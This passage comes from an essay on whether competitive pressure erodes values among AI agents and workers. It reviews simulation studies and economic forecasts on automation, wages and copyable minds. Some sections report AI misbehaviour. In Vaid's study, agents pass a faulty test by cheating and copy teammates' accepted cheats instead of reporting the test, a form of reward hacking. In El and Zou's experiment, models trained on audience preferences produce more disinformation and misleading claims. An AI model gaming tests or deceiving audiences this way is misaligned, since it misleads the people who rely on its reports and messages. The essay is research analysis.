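| Norm enforcer | Also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | The same, but relaxed when the average farm shares under 40% | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing collapsed fastest among the altruists. By the last 20 rounds, it had fallen to about 6% under each of the first three constitutions. The norm enforcers kept sharing longer than the plain enforcers, but they refused so many trades that humans got a larger share of a smaller amount of beer. Sharing lasted longest under the pragmatic version, although it declined there too.

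The reason is that refusing to trade helps only a majority. Let u be the share of selfish farms and s the share of beer that enforcers give away. Suppose enforcers trade only with each other. An enforcer then finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and invests 1 − s of its beer. A selfish farm finds one with probability u and invests everything. Enforcers expand faster only if

(1 − s)(1 − u) > u

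If s is one half, this holds only while selfish farms make up less than a third of the population. Beyond that point, the enforcers mostly harm themselves by refusing. Chassang proves that if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of ten farms would spend only about 0.2% of the time dominated by enforcers, and larger populations even less. In theory, pragmatic enforcers avoid this by acting like selfish farms until they are a large enough majority, and only then sharing and refusing outsiders.

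A value can therefore last longer if its holders relax it under pressure. OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safeguards when a rival releases a risky system is similar only in part. While they were strong, the farms also refused to deal with selfish partners, and the clause includes nothing like that.

The principles also declined for reasons other than selection. Each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of the ten places in its constitution from scratch. Any given principle therefore had a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round, and only about 8% would survive 100 rounds even if every farm expanded equally. The agents also revised their whole constitutions every round, and notes about seed yields tended to replace promises to humans. Chassang did not run a version that assigned new farms at random, so we can't tell how much of the decline was due to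 selection. The enforcers' constitutions also mention humans more than once, which may have helped sharing survive the rewriting.

The four constitutions ranked in the same order with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B. This ranking depends on farms being able to read each other's principles before they trade, which few real trading partners can do.

### Training on what wins customers

AI developers more often change a model by training it on feedback than by letting agents go bankrupt. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when that feedback comes from an audience's choices. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played 20 audience members, who each chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the models either on the winning messages alone or on both the winning messages and the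 audience's reasons. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training on both.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

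The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama produced less disinformation on social media after training, even though its posts won more often. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of a biography, misleading claims and populism rose again on average, but election disinformation did not rise and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

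Qwen's trained version won only 50.5% of its sales contests against the untrained version, yet its misleading claims rose by two-fifths. That rise looks more like a side effect of training than a consequence of getting better at winning. Training the models on randomly chosen messages would have tested this, but El and Zou report no such comparison.

The sales gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), about the same rate as the simulated audience. But they never received a product, so they could not punish a false claim.

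### Price wars among AI firms

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), AI agents run five firms that sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm starts with 500 units of cash, pays 1 for every item it buys and 2 a day in overheads, and closes if its cash falls below zero. About 30 customers arrive each day, compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest. If each firm got an equal share of the customers and each customer bought one item, a price of about 1.33 would cover a firm's costs before tax.

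The 500 units provide less slack than they seem to, because each firm also loses 5% of its cash every day. A firm that bought and sold nothing would go bankrupt in about 51 days, rather than the 250 it would last without that daily loss.

When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, mostly after undercutting each other. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. Each figure covers 15 firms across three runs.

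Karten and colleagues then told some firms never to sell below cost. When each customer saw only one firm, giving three of the five firms this instruction kept bankruptcies to 20% or less. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of firms failed even when every firm had the instruction. This is probably because the cheapest firm then wins every sale, so its rivals can run out of money even if no firm sells at a loss. The experiment is one of the few to vary competitive exposure on purpose, in this case by changing how many firms each customer compares. However, no firm copies the survivors, so a way of setting prices can disappear but not spread.

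Results from a second market, for used cars, are more encouraging about honesty. One dishonest operator controlled up to nine of the 12 sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers could see each seller's reputation, and the operator took only 10–17% of revenue even with nine sellers.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Agents can also copy each other without any of them going bankrupt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though most of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna.

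When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The replicator formula gives the same rise if the growth gap between cheats and honest agents is about 41% a round. But no agent grew, failed or left descendants, so the whole rise was adaptation, and it happened without any change to the agents' training.

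Imitation can also stop quickly. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Similar models may behave differently, since in another study cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### What happens when researchers change the slack

To test whether a lack of slack makes competition select against a value, a researcher needs agents that differ in that value, newcomers that inherit it, and a control in which success doesn't affect which agents are copied. The researcher also has to vary the slack while keeping everything else the same.

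A few studies have done the last of these without selection. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) cut the number of turns an agent had to finish its own task. Agents did favours for others in 86% of cases with 15 turns, 43% with eight, and none with four. But with four turns they completed 98% of their own tasks, and when instructed to help where possible, they did favours in 87% of cases. So they had stopped helping while they still had enough turns to help. Someone measuring slack who waits for it to reach zero may therefore notice too late that a value has been lost.

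In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small models spent energy on tokens and earned it by answering questions. Halving the number of questions available had mixed effects on survival. Donations depended much more on the goal the agents were given than on scarcity. Agents told to maximise their own energy donated nothing in either setting. When told to maximise the group's total energy, one model spent 29% of its actions on donations in the standard setting and 24% under scarcity.

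*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) and *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) also compare plentiful and scarce conditions in games where agents draw on a shared resource.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full test. It simulates hunter-gatherers, starting with two agents of each of four moral types, and children inherit their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type was still alive after 80 steps.

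| Moral type | Plentiful food (8 runs) | Scarce food (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 4 | 2 |
| Helps those who help others | 2 | 3 |
| Helps only family | 6 | 0 |
| Selfish | 2 | 1 |

Scarcity did not favour selfish agents, which survived in a quarter of runs whether food was scarce or plentiful. Scarcity seems to have hurt agents who helped only their families, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. Each type started with two agents, so one failed hunt could end a lineage, and the experiment had no control with random births. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selfish agents did badly everywhere, but when food was plentiful, agents who rewarded helpfulness survived no more often than selfish ones.

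| | Agents differ | Newcomers inherit | Control without selection | Slack varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chassang | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| El and Zou | Their messages do | Through training | No | No |
| Karten and colleagues | In some runs | No | No | No, only exposure |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No study appears to have combined all four in a market. The token market would be easy to adapt. With a starting balance of 10,000, an agent that wrote 310 tokens would last 47 rounds, so few agents would go bankrupt in 25 rounds and selection would nearly stop. If the market instead replaced the two least profitable agents each round, the larger balance would make no difference, just as Ash's savings don't stop Birch from outgrowing it. A good test would try both rules at several levels of slack and pair each version with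 a control that replaces the same number of agents at random. The numbers should match because each replacement gives the rewriting another chance to change the agents. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the neutral runs replaced almost three times as many agents as the market that fined errors.

### From small markets to real ones

The biggest difference between these experiments and real markets is the size of the costs. The experiments impose costs of half of all output or nearly three times revenue, compared with 2% for Ash's checks and a fraction of a percent for Anthropic's current classifiers. Researchers choose large costs to get results within a few dozen rounds. If a 50% cost takes 14 rounds to have its effect, a 2% cost in the same game would take hundreds, and in real markets the capital needed for growth would slow the effect further.

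Real customers are also more demanding than those in the token market, who paid the same for right and wrong answers. This corresponds to the case in Lo and Zhao's model where support is no better directed to useful agents than to useless ones. A real customer would soon drop a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but might keep an agent that skips checks when the omission is rarely noticeable.

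Time is the hardest part of the experiment to translate to real companies, because a round has no fixed length. If a company dropped its least profitable prompts every week and copied the best, 25 rounds would take about six months, roughly as long as a leading model stays current. Selection among prompts could then finish before the developer trains a successor. Companies already keep instructions that perform well and discard the rest, without needing to know why a prompt is cheap to run.

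A company with thousands of agents could run the missing experiment. It would give some groups of agents a larger compute allowance than others. It would choose which prompts to copy based on profit in half of the groups and at random in the rest. It would also regularly test all the groups for a quality that no customer pays for.

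## Forecasts of slack in an automated economy

Researchers set the number of agents in the market in the experiments with AI agents, but in an automated economy anyone who could rent a computer might add another copy of a good agent. This ease of copying is the main reason to expect AI workers to have little slack.

### How copying lowers pay

Suppose a bookkeeping agent earns $10 an hour and runs on a computer that costs $2 an hour to rent. Whoever collects its pay has $8 an hour left and can afford to spend $1 of it on checking filings.

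1. A second copy would also earn $8 an hour above its costs, so people run more copies.
2. With more copies offering the same work, clients pay less for it.
3. Running another copy still makes money at $5 an hour, and at $3.
4. People stop adding copies once an hour of work pays about $2. An agent that spends $1 an hour on checks now makes a loss.

A shortage of human accountants can last for years because new ones take years to train, whereas a copied agent is ready at once. Copying removes the slack even if there are too few computers to bring pay down to $2. If every computer is in use and clients still pay $6, people who want to run agents will bid up the rent to about $6, and the spare $4 will go to the owners of the computers.

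Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to human pay. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do all human work would massively increase the supply of labour. If AGIs multiplied faster than factories and tools, each worker would have less equipment to work with, and wages would fall. If a computer could do a person's job for $2 an hour, the job's wage would be too low for someone who needs $5 an hour for food and rent.

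### How close to subsistence

Hanson also gives a reason to expect near-subsistence incomes that doesn't depend on copying. In *This is the Dream Time* he calculates that an income that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, while our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Growth therefore has to slow, and unless strong central controls stop them, groups that choose large families will eventually outgrow the economy and income per person will fall to near subsistence. He calls our exceptionally rich period the "dreamtime". One reader objected that whoever is in charge would restrict reproduction wherever it caused problems.

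Copying could bring the same result much sooner. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines "ems", computer emulations of human brains that think and work like the people scanned. Once ems of 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers know 1,000 useful ways to adjust them, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware they run on. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. They would be poor by this measure but never hungry or sick, and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds.

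A factor of four is a wide range. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor, the reviewer asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%.

| Pay relative to the cost of running the em | Share of pay left over |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 75% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 1.01 times | 1% |

In the first two rows, but not the third, an em could afford a value that costs 2% of its pay. A forecast of "near-subsistence wages" is therefore too vague to show which values would survive. Even a well-paid em could lose share to one that spent its spare income on making copies of itself, just as Ash loses share to Birch despite being profitable.

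Hanson also expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, because ems do most of the work and spend most of their pay on hardware. Labour's share of income is therefore a poor measure of workers' slack.

### Bostrom's two futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argues, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that copying would lower incomes, because a population of uploaded minds could double in days or less and no economy could grow as fast. Suppose the number of minds doubles every week and output doubles every year. After ten weeks there are 1,024 minds for each original one, output is 14% higher, and income per mind is about 1/900 of what it was. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

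Bostrom describes two ways evolution could end badly. In one, minds hire specialised modules for arithmetic, language and finally decisions, until nobody conscious is left to enjoy the wealth. In the other, workers remain conscious, but unending dull work replaces humour, love, art and play. He doesn't predict either outcome, but argues that we have no good reason to assume evolution will avoid them.

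Some apparently useless activities might survive as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and poetry or generosity might similarly show a mind's fitness. Bostrom doubts that signaling would protect much. Many such displays evolved to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying wouldn't need to do, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays. Some displays, such as gang violence, also aren't worth keeping.

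He distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Minds that keep their hobbies might die out, or they might survive without declining in number but own an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Slack can prevent the first without preventing the second. He also thinks communities might give up their way of life as soon as they foresaw losing, and so adapt long before any selection took place.

Bostrom proposes changing which minds succeed, for example by taxing those that outsource everything and subsidising the others. A single country that did this would fall behind countries that didn't, so he concludes that only a "singleton" could do it, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a self-enforcing shared moral code.

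In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three things that could each prevent competition from producing a future almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or a defensive advantage, meaning weapons and defences that let a community ignore its rivals. If there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 60% chance of no defensive advantage given that both are missing, there is a 15% chance that all three are missing. The chance of an unchosen future is then at least 15%, assuming competition decides the outcome whenever all three are missing. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular figure, but it is hard to dismiss the possibility without being very confident about at least one of the three.

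Farming is his historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

### When workers stop being scarce

The most explicit account of how human wages could fall comes from two economists. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into tasks. Machines or people can do the automated tasks, and only people can do the rest. Workers earn more than machines as long as

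L/(1 − Φ) < K/Φ

where L is the amount of labour, K the amount of capital and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. The left side is the labour available for each human-only task, and the right side is the capital available for each automated one.

In Korinek and Suh's starting figures, machines can do 61% of tasks, and there are 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. That leaves 2.6 units of labour for each human-only task and 7.6 units of capital for each automated one, so labour is scarce and well paid. If capital didn't grow, these two ratios would be equal once machines could do 82% of tasks. Beyond that point, some workers have to take jobs that machines also do, and every worker's wage equals the return on a unit of capital. By Korinek and Suh's formulas, the wage would fall by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5, and the return on a unit of capital would roughly triple.

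In practice people would use some of those returns to build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages depend on whether automation or investment proceeds faster. Korinek and Suh simulated several cases.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Automation continues at its traditional pace | They keep growing, with output up about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
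| Machines can do every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | They collapse, then recover from about year nine |

Workers who earn what a machine earns would not necessarily be poor, because machines may become far more productive. If AI also automates research, wages in the model can rise with output even after labour is no longer scarce.

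Limited natural resources have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh assign 10% of income to an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even at the traditional pace of automation.

### Who would own the slack

In the same model, the lasting slack would likely go to owners of land, minerals and anything else that investors can't reproduce. Investors can build more chips, robots and power stations, so a high return on any of them attracts investment until the return falls to the normal rate. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns for a while, possibly a long one, and then become ordinary capital.

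*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) makes this less certain. Even a fixed stock of compute earns a lasting rent only if people want more processing than it can deliver. The rent on land depends on how much more people buy when automated goods get cheaper. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a month on such goods and their prices halve. If it buys one and a half times as many, it spends $750 and has $250 more to bid for a home in a good location, so rents rise. If it buys three times as many, it spends $1,500 and has less to bid, so rents fall.

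Whether AI developers keep any slack depends on how easily rivals can enter. In the example below, the computer costs $2 an hour to supply, including a normal return for its owner.

| | Clients pay per hour | Extra for owners of compute, energy and land | Extra for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry, plenty of compute | $2 | $0 | $0 |
| Free entry, scarce compute | $6 | $4 | $0 |
| A few dominant developers, plenty of compute | $6 | $0 | $4 |

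The agent has no slack in any of these markets. With free entry and plenty of compute, clients get the surplus as lower prices, and careful conduct survives only if they pay for it. Where compute is scarce, its owners could afford to insist on careful agents, but they have little reason to ask how those who rent it behave. A few dominant developers could either pay for safety out of their own margins or keep the money as profit.

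*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests whether the AI owner's markup rises as automation deepens, which would give developers more slack over time. Having few sellers doesn't guarantee rising markups. Hanson expects firms in the em economy to have larger market shares but lower markups than today's firms.

### What happens to people who own capital

Someone who owns shares or land can live well without a wage. In a conversation described on Econlib, Hanson agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that humans could keep consuming far more than they need while a much larger number of machines earned only subsistence. Human owners could then spend money acting on values that no AI worker could afford to act on.

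Ownership of capital would probably be very unequal. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. The amount workers earn doesn't have to fall with it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income disappears only if the loss of human-only tasks outweighs the gains from better tools and a more productive economy. If it disappears, workers have nothing to save, and existing owners buy all the new capital.

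Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also derive a condition under which all national income goes to owners of capital, and they recommend a tax-funded basic income. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect inequality to keep growing among the owners themselves, in favour of the most patient and sophisticated investors. Patience also helps owners who hold a costly value, as it did in Blume and Easley's model, but only if the owners who hold that value are the patient ones.

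These forecasts depend on many assumptions. *Dos Capital* lists several of those behind Trammell and Patel's argument, including that people can still make sensible decisions when AI systems are much smarter than they are, and that everyone respects property rights indefinitely.

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued in 2025 that people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in those roles, the institutions would have less reason to look after them. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from data centres instead of wages would have less need for healthy, educated citizens and would mostly have to please the data centres' owners. Each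 loss of influence makes the next more likely, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

Taxes might slow this down. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes a British case in which the government combines a robot tax, a digital services tax and a policy of keeping more computing in the country. Together these raise about 5.2% of output, but foreign owners still end up with about half of the capital stock. Citizens might live comfortably on such revenue for years, but their slack would depend on a government that no longer needed their work.

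### Contests that agreement can end and contests it can't

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything. Human values might still hold their own, because people could have AI systems compete on their behalf. He asks whether serving good values would put those systems at a disadvantage.

Some contests leave every participant worse off. Two countries may each spend a fortune on weapons only because the other does, or several groups may race through space and use up resources that all of them wanted. All of them would prefer to slow down, so an agreement to do so can help everyone. Making such an agreement credible is hard, but Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help.

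In other contests, one side doesn't want to stop. Carlsmith imagines agents, which he calls "locusts", that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have a reason to agree not to burn it, because it needs the galaxy's material to make them. A locust would lose nothing it cared about by burning the galaxy, so nobody could offer it a better deal.

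Everyday competition can mix the two. A common rule like the Factory Acts is enough if Ash and Birch would both rather check filings, but if Birch's owner cares only about growth, Ash needs a law that binds Birch against its owner's wishes.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that good values bring no inherent disadvantage. Under this assumption, someone with good values can copy anything a rival does to gain resources, then use those resources differently.

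Suppose two funds each own half of the world's capital. One will eventually build hospitals and the other will make paperclips. If both reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, each still owns half after a century. But if the hospital fund refuses investments that depend on deceiving people, and so grows by only 9% a year, its share falls to about 29% over the same period.

Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption could fail:

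- Some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and others don't.
- The most effective strategy may itself cause suffering.
- People with good values may have to protect frail human bodies, which gives their enemies a target.
- An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the cost of checking them.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- A reckless agent may act while a thoughtful one is still deciding.

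The assumption is most plausible for values about how resources are ultimately used, because their holder can put off acting on them. The hospital fund can wait a century to spend its money, though today's patients would go without its help. Nobody can postpone honesty like this, because it applies to every deal made in the meantime. Ash's checks and an AI developer's safety tests can't be postponed either, so the assumption gives them little protection.

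An audience member asked Carlsmith whether these asymmetries might sometimes favour good values. They could, since liars can lose trading partners and reckless agents can destroy themselves.

If good values are at a disadvantage, Carlsmith sees little alternative to preventing some kinds of competitor from arising or growing. This frightens him, because a power strong enough to do so could also bring tyranny or stagnation, but he still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such prevention. He is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless, because the locusts would have to be intelligent and might well be conscious.

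### Whether competition made human values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that things worth having can survive intense competition. Plankton compete fiercely for light in a nearly uniform ocean, yet they remain diverse because once one type becomes common, other species gain by specialising against it. Humans also evolved under harsh competition and developed affection, curiosity and a sense of fairness.

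Millidge argues that groups whose members cooperate can beat individuals who don't. Friendship helps people find allies, and anger makes them punish cheats. Slack, in contrast, mostly lets values drift at random, and random changes are seldom improvements, so slack doesn't guarantee good conduct.

Cooperation benefits agents only if they have roughly similar power, so that several of them together can restrain any one. They must also be able to gain from trade, communicate well, catch cheats and remember how others behaved. Millidge also thinks that values exist partly because thinking takes a lot of effort. It is easier for agents to follow a rule against stealing than to calculate each time whether stealing would benefit them.

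Repeated dealings discourage cheating because a cheat can lose future business. Suppose an agent could gain $50 by cheating a supplier, but would then lose $5 a month in profit from that supplier. Cheating loses money if they would otherwise have traded for more than ten months. But if the agent's owner can start a fresh copy under a new name and keep trading with the supplier, the owner keeps the $50 without losing the monthly profit.

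Millidge admits that AI agents may fail to meet these conditions in other ways. Some could become much more powerful than the rest, or clever enough to work out exactly when cheating is safe. But he also suggests that AI systems might find deception almost impossible if they could read one another's internal states.

One reader replied that neither slack nor competition systematically produces goodness, and Millidge mostly agreed. Another pointed to how humans have treated other animals. People cooperate with those who can help or resist them, and treat many weaker creatures badly. Millidge accepts that cooperation among AI systems needn't include people. This objection seems to defeat the more comforting reading of his argument, because similar power is one of his conditions for cooperation and people may not have it for long. People would need to keep something AI systems want, such as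 the well-directed rewards in Lo and Zhao's model.

### Which indicators would move first

| Scenario | First indicator to watch |
|---|---|
| Copying removes AI workers' slack | Price of an hour of routine agent work, divided by the rent of the computer |
| Human wages fall to what machines earn | Return on capital |
| Owners of chips hold the slack | Rent of existing chips, compared with the cost of making new ones |
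| Owners of land and energy hold it | Price of sites with power connections, once chip rents are falling |
| A few developers hold it | Developers' margins after research and training |
| People gradually lose influence | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages |
| A race leaves everyone worse off | Rivals' spending, if it rises while their market shares stay the same |
| Good values have an inherent disadvantage | Growth of firms that reject limits even when those limits would save them money |
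| Competition rewards cooperation | Business an agent loses after customers learn that it cheated |

Wages would be a late and misleading signal. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, they rise slightly before they collapse, while automation pushes up the return on capital from the start. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models a similar pattern, in which wages first rise as computers improve, because machines and people make each other more productive, and can fall later as machines take over most jobs. A high return on capital isn't conclusive either, since monopoly or greater risk can also raise it.

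*Why Age of Em Will Happen* suggests a broader comparison between what the world pays for human brains and what it pays for computer hardware and software. When Hanson wrote it, more than half of world income went to pay for human brains, far more than went to computers. This ratio would show work shifting from humans to computers, but only after the shift was well under way, and it wouldn't show who had the slack.

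### Dates

Few of these forecasts include dates. In his book, Hanson expects cheap ems "within perhaps a century" of 2016, followed by an economy that doubles every few weeks and an em era that lasts only a year or two of calendar time. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability by then. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he estimated from experts' reports of past progress that ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human ability. AI has since advanced far faster, so the first copyable workers are AI agents rather than emulated people. His date for ems is therefore little help in predicting when the slack of AI workers will disappear.

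Korinek and Suh based their five-year and 20-year scenarios on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's statement in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Counted from then, the scenarios reach full automation in 2028 and 2043. These dates are assumptions in the model, so they aren't evidence of when wages will fall. Bostrom says only that the "long run" may be quite short once minds can copy themselves.
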